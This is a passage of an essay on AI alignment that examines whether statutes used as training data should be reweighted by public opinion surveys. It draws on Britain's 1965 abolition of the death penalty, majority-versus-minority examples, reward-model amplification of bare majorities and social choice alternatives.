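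Other theorists reach a similar conclusion by arguing from equality. In *Measuring Political Inequality*, Bartels (2023) discusses the philosopher Kolodny, who rejected the idea that people have a claim to the policies they prefer. Kolodny thinks justice requires an equal opportunity to influence decisions, because giving some people less influence treats them as inferior. The political theorist Robert Dahl likewise asked for everyone's interests to be considered equally and for their votes to count equally, which still leaves winners and losers.

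If these theorists are right, popularity is the wrong thing to measure, because an unpopular law can have full authority. Even a popular law can lack it if, for instance, a lobby wrote it and the legislators who passed it didn't know. But this view gives little support to training on statutes as they stand. North Carolina's Jim Crow legislatures fail any procedural test, and so does a process in which bills die because a well-funded group had better access to the people who schedule votes. Scudder and Grillos treat persistent conflict between policy and opinion, or between policy and one minority's opinion, as a sign that the process may be unfair. A developer could likewise use surveys as a reason to look into how a law came about, which is a more modest use than turning the survey result into a weight.

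A developer might answer that the statutes' authority doesn't matter, because they serve only as evidence of what people want. On that view, correcting them just improves the measurement, which is hard to object to. But the developer can then no longer claim that the model's values come from democratically enacted law, which was Nay's reason for preferring statutes to polls. The corrected corpus is an estimate of public opinion in the wording of statutes, and no legislature enacted it.

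### What a gap between law and opinion can mean

The second step is also hard to justify, even if the surveys contain no errors. A gap between law and public opinion may mean that legislators ignored the public, but it may also mean that they knew something most people did not, or that they were protecting someone. Scudder and Grillos accept that either can be a good reason to go against public opinion. Gilens, whose data did much to publicise these gaps, also denies that perfect responsiveness would be best, since majorities can be shortsighted and minority rights matter too (quoted in Bartels).

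Constitutional rights are the clearest case against correcting law by majority opinion, because people write them down so that a later majority can't easily remove them. Some ordinary statutes, such as bans on discrimination, serve a similar purpose. Weighting laws by their support in surveys would tend to remove these laws' influence just when a majority turned against the people they protect.

As with traded votes, a count of supporters leaves out how much people care. Suppose 1,000 people live near an airport and a law bans night flights. The 400 who live under the flight path would each pay $200 a year to keep the ban. The other 600 would each pay $20 a year to get the late flights back. The ban is worth $80,000 a year to its supporters and costs its opponents $12,000, but only 40 per cent of residents support it, so survey weighting would discard it.

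The sugar quota described earlier also has a minority with far more at stake per person. There, though, ten producers gain $800 million between them while 100 million households lose $1 billion. A legislature hears from both minorities, and can be wrong to give way to the second. A yes-or-no survey can't distinguish the two laws at all, because it finds a majority against each. (Dollars are a crude measure of strength of feeling, since a rich person will pay more than a poor one for the same night's sleep.)

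AI developers already face this problem when people choose between pairs of answers. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, developers can't distinguish a population that barely cares from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views if they have only one comparison per person. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the mix of views. Survey designers could apply this by asking respondents to choose among several laws.

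Someone must then decide how to combine strengths of feeling, and polling cannot show which method is right. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Adding up the benefits makes the answers equal. Multiplying them, which penalises inequality, favours the first answer, because if we take one person from each half, 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

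### When the same side always wins

A contribution to the forum Ryan introduced describes a hypothetical society of 51 per cent men and 49 per cent women, in which all the men agree with each other and all the women disagree with them. If policy always follows the majority, the men win every time. If policy follows each side about half the time, the government scores much worse on congruence, but many people would think it fairer.

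Suppose a population is 51 per cent men and 49 per cent women, and its legislature has passed 100 laws. Only the men favour 50 of them, and only the women favour the rest. An accurate survey would find 51 per cent support for the men's laws and 49 per cent for the women's. Survey weighting would give the men's laws a weight of 1 and drop the women's. The share of the training data with majority support would rise from 50 to 100 per cent, but the model would learn nothing about what nearly half the population wants.

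The developer could instead weight each law by the share of people who support it, which gives weights of 0.51 and 0.49. That protects the women, but it weakens the correction everywhere else. A bailout with 30 per cent support would keep nearly half the influence of a law with 65 per cent support.

No real country is so neatly divided, but some people are repeatedly in the minority. Bartels notes that one can call this equal treatment, because everyone's preference counts the same towards the majority, or unequal treatment, because some people routinely get their way and others don't.

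Ordinary training can make the imbalance worse. In the usual kind of reward model, the difference between two answers' scores predicts how often people will prefer one to the other. If 51 per cent prefer answer A to answer B, the difference is ln(0.51 ÷ 0.49), or about 0.04. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training then multiplies the odds of A over B by e raised to the power of β × 0.04, where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. For a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer, the results are:

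| β | Chance that the trained model gives answer A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 25 | 73% |
| 50 | 88% |
| 100 | 98% |

So if a bare majority of raters prefers an answer, the model can end up giving it almost every time. When there are more than two answers, scoring them this way amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks answers by how often people prefer each one to a randomly chosen alternative. It favours answers that many people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate, which may help a compromise beat a divisive majority position. Critics complain that it rewards blandness.

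### Britain's abolition of the death penalty

In December 1964 the Labour MP Sydney Silverman asked the House of Commons to end hanging for murder. That month the polling firm NOP found that 67 per cent of people wanted to keep it and 26 per cent to abolish it, according to AMSR's *Is support for capital punishment growing*, a review of archived polls. Parliament passed the bill in 1965 on a free vote, in which the parties did not tell their MPs how to vote. In 1966, 82 per cent of the public wanted hanging back. Homans concludes in *Swinging Sixties* that abolition reflected no great change in public opinion.

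In 1964, 28 per cent of the people who gave NOP a definite view supported abolishing the death penalty. Survey weighting would have given the act a weight of zero, or close to −1 if the developer allowed negative weights. The weight would have stayed there for a long time. The Conversation's *Support for the death penalty drops to lowest recorded level in Britain* reports that 74 per cent of people in 1986 and 57 per cent in 1999 thought the death penalty was the most appropriate sentence for some crimes. The figure later fell to 48 per cent.

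*The Abolition of the Death Penalty in the United Kingdom* (Knowles, 2015) recounts how Silverman answered MPs who worried about the polls. He asked them to imagine the public demanding the death of a man they knew it would be wrong to kill. He argued that MPs had to answer to the voters for what they did, but weren't obliged to do something they believed was wrong. He added that the public might change its mind the next morning. This was a poor prediction, since opinion hardly moved for thirty years, but his main argument doesn't depend on it. In *1964 Speech on the Abolition of the Death Penalty*, Silverman (1964) also pointed out that a government had already ended hanging for about five sixths of murders in 1957 without anyone asking for a referendum or a Gallup poll.

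Later events gave the abolitionists some support. In 1998 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of Mahmood Mattan, a Somali man hanged in 1952, after investigators found evidence that the police had suppressed. In 1994 Michael Howard, the Home Secretary, who had once favoured bringing hanging back, told the Commons he had come to see that the courts could make mistakes. MPs voted against restoring hanging that year by 403 to 159.

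Most people in Britain wanted to keep hanging, so a value learner that inferred otherwise from the 1965 act would have been wrong about them, and the correction would have been accurate. Anyone who objects to the correction must think either that Parliament's process gave the act an authority that polls lack, or that abolition was right. The second reason doesn't work as a general rule, because supporters of the death penalty could describe the same events as an elite imposing its morals on an unwilling public. A rule of trusting legislators who defy the majority would also leave Alaska's wolf-hunting law and the rescue of Wall Street uncorrected.

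The first reason is more useful, because developers can check how a law came about. Parliament added a clause under which the 1965 act would expire in 1970 unless both Houses voted to keep it, which they did in December 1969. Between 1965 and 1994, supporters of hanging brought the question back to Parliament 13 times. All of this happened in public, after decades of argument. By contrast, the copied asbestos bills had a misleading title, and sponsors of copied bills often didn't know who had written them. A poll might find a majority against both kinds of law, but developers can tell them apart fairly well from the legislative record. This works only for contested laws, and most provisions leave hardly any record of debate.

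### Leaving the law alone is also a choice

Supporters of correction can reasonably reply that a developer who gives every statute the same weight has still chosen the weights. Equal weights preserve whatever advantage the affluent and organised interests had when the laws passed, and a value learner would extend that advantage, also without a vote, to situations that no legislature considered. On Kolodny's account, this advantage is a particular wrong because influence that follows wealth marks other people as inferior.

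The reply shows that inaction needs a defence, but it doesn't show that majority opinion is the right remedy. The minority that prevails over a majority may be ten sugar producers, or it may be the 16 men under sentence of death whom the government reprieved when the 1965 act came in. The size of the gap in a poll doesn't indicate which kind of minority a law serves.

Weighting statutes by opinion also leaves more to the developer than weighting them equally. Anyone can check that every statute has the same weight, but to weight them by opinion, the developer must choose the survey questions, the date, the population and the treatment of people who don't know. According to AMSR, the polling firm YouGov found in 2022 that 40 per cent of people supported bringing back the death penalty for murder in general and 55 per cent for multiple murders. Suppose the developer counts everyone else as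 a supporter of abolition and assumes a total error of 5.2 points, as in the earlier example of a survey of 1,000 people. The first question then gives the 1965 act a weight of 0.95 and the second gives it a weight of zero or less, so one firm's results from a single year would justify either treatment.

It isn't obvious who would be entitled to make such choices. A legislature that set the weights would be judging its own work. A national statistics office could run the surveys competently, but it has no mandate to decide which laws should count. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) proposes using social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, to settle which people give input, what they are asked and how developers combine the answers. This would make the decisions public, so critics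 could compare them. But Arrow's theorem rules out a method with every desirable property, so someone still has to choose which one to give up.

If the developer decides, a private process replaces a public one, even though it uses public opinion. Kolt and colleagues point out that the law often requires officials to give reasons for their decisions, which lets others challenge them. A company that cuts a statute's weight from 1 to zero owes nobody an explanation. Kolt and colleagues also worry that AI systems that choose which laws to follow could undermine the equal application of law and, over time, the rule of law itself. Developers could reduce these dangers by publishing their survey questions and the weights they give to statutes, and letting outsiders contest them. That would make the process more accountable, but citizens still would not have authorised it.

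### Other ways to use law and opinion

There are alternatives to survey weighting and equal weighting. Two useful tests of these alternatives are the 1965 act and an obscure clause that a lobby wrote and no pollster has asked about.

| Approach | The 1965 abolition act | The lobby's clause | Who makes the main choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Full influence | Full influence | Legislatures |
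| Survey weighting | No influence for decades | Mostly unchanged | The developer |
| Survey weighting within rights limits | No influence until Britain accepted a right against execution | Mostly unchanged | The developer and whoever lists the rights |
| Referendums | Probably repealed | Unchanged unless someone forces a vote | Voters |
| Citizens' assemblies | Hard to predict | Unchanged unless it reaches the agenda | Randomly chosen citizens and whoever sets their agenda |
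| Law as limits on conduct | Binding | Binding | Legislatures |
| Law and opinion as separate signals | Recorded with the public's opposition | Recorded with no opinion data | The developer, when the two conflict |

Under rights limits, surveys could reduce a law's influence unless the law protects a recognised right. This should preserve the influence of many bans on discrimination. It would not have protected Britain's 1965 act abolishing the death penalty for murder, because the European Convention on Human Rights expressly allowed the death penalty. Britain did not ratify the protocol banning it in peacetime until 1999. A list of rights protects minorities whose claims have already been accepted, but some of the most important laws are passed before those claims gain acceptance.

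Referendums have an authority that surveys lack, because every voter can take part and knows the result will count. But they still ignore how strongly voters feel, and a minority of 49 per cent still loses. In Britain, a referendum would probably have brought back hanging. In a 1995 poll that AMSR cites, 76 per cent of people said the death penalty was sometimes justified and 80 per cent wanted a referendum on it. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence and deliberate before they decide, comes closer to what Habermas had in mind. But like deliberative polls, assemblies could examine only a few laws. Scudder and Grillos also note that little research has compared how seriously governments in different countries take assemblies' conclusions.

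If developers use law only to limit an AI system's conduct, most of the case for correcting the law by majority opinion disappears. An AI agent that respects copyright only where copyright is popular is not obeying the law. The lobby's clause would also bind the agent, but only where the clause applies. Grossly unjust laws would still be a problem, and developers would have to find the system's goals somewhere else.

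Some critics think preferences are the wrong place to look for those goals. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which predates the similarly named Duke project, argues against treating human values as preferences and rationality as satisfying them. Expected utility theory, the usual formal account of rational choice, places no limits on which preferences are acceptable, so it provides no grounds for objecting to a majority that wants to persecute someone. The paper proposes aligning each AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and having everyone with a stake negotiate those standards.

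On this view, surveying people about whether they like a statute is the wrong test. Some statutes would still be valuable, because the law already sets out what doctors, trustees and company directors owe to the people who depend on them. Those duties may be reasonable standards for an AI in a similar role even if most of the public has never heard of them. But negotiation favours people who are organised enough to take part, so Olson's problem would return unless someone made sure that patients had as much say as hospital chains.

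The remaining option is to keep law and opinion separate. A model could learn both that Parliament abolished hanging in 1965 and that most people wanted to keep it, and could tell a user both facts if asked. Of the approaches in the table, this one requires the fewest contestable decisions before training, but it postpones the hardest one, which is what the model should do when it has to act on a question where law and opinion conflict.

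Social choice researchers have methods for acting under disagreement. One is a maximal lottery, which picks answers at random with probabilities that no rival set of probabilities can beat in a majority comparison. In the earlier budget surplus example, where each option lost a majority vote to another, it would choose tax cuts, hospitals and roads a third of the time each. But if one answer beats every other, even by 51 to 49, the lottery always picks it. Halpern and colleagues also describe training several reward models that together reproduce the public's disagreements, then drawing on each in proportion. In the divided society, such a system would give the women's answer 49 per cent of the time.

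That could work well for essays or advice, where variety does no harm. It would be a strange way to decide whether to reveal someone's old criminal record, because the person's privacy would depend on chance. Decisions like that need one rule for everyone. There is a strong case for taking that rule from the law, even where the law is unpopular, because people can look it up, challenge it in court and vote for legislators who promise to change it.
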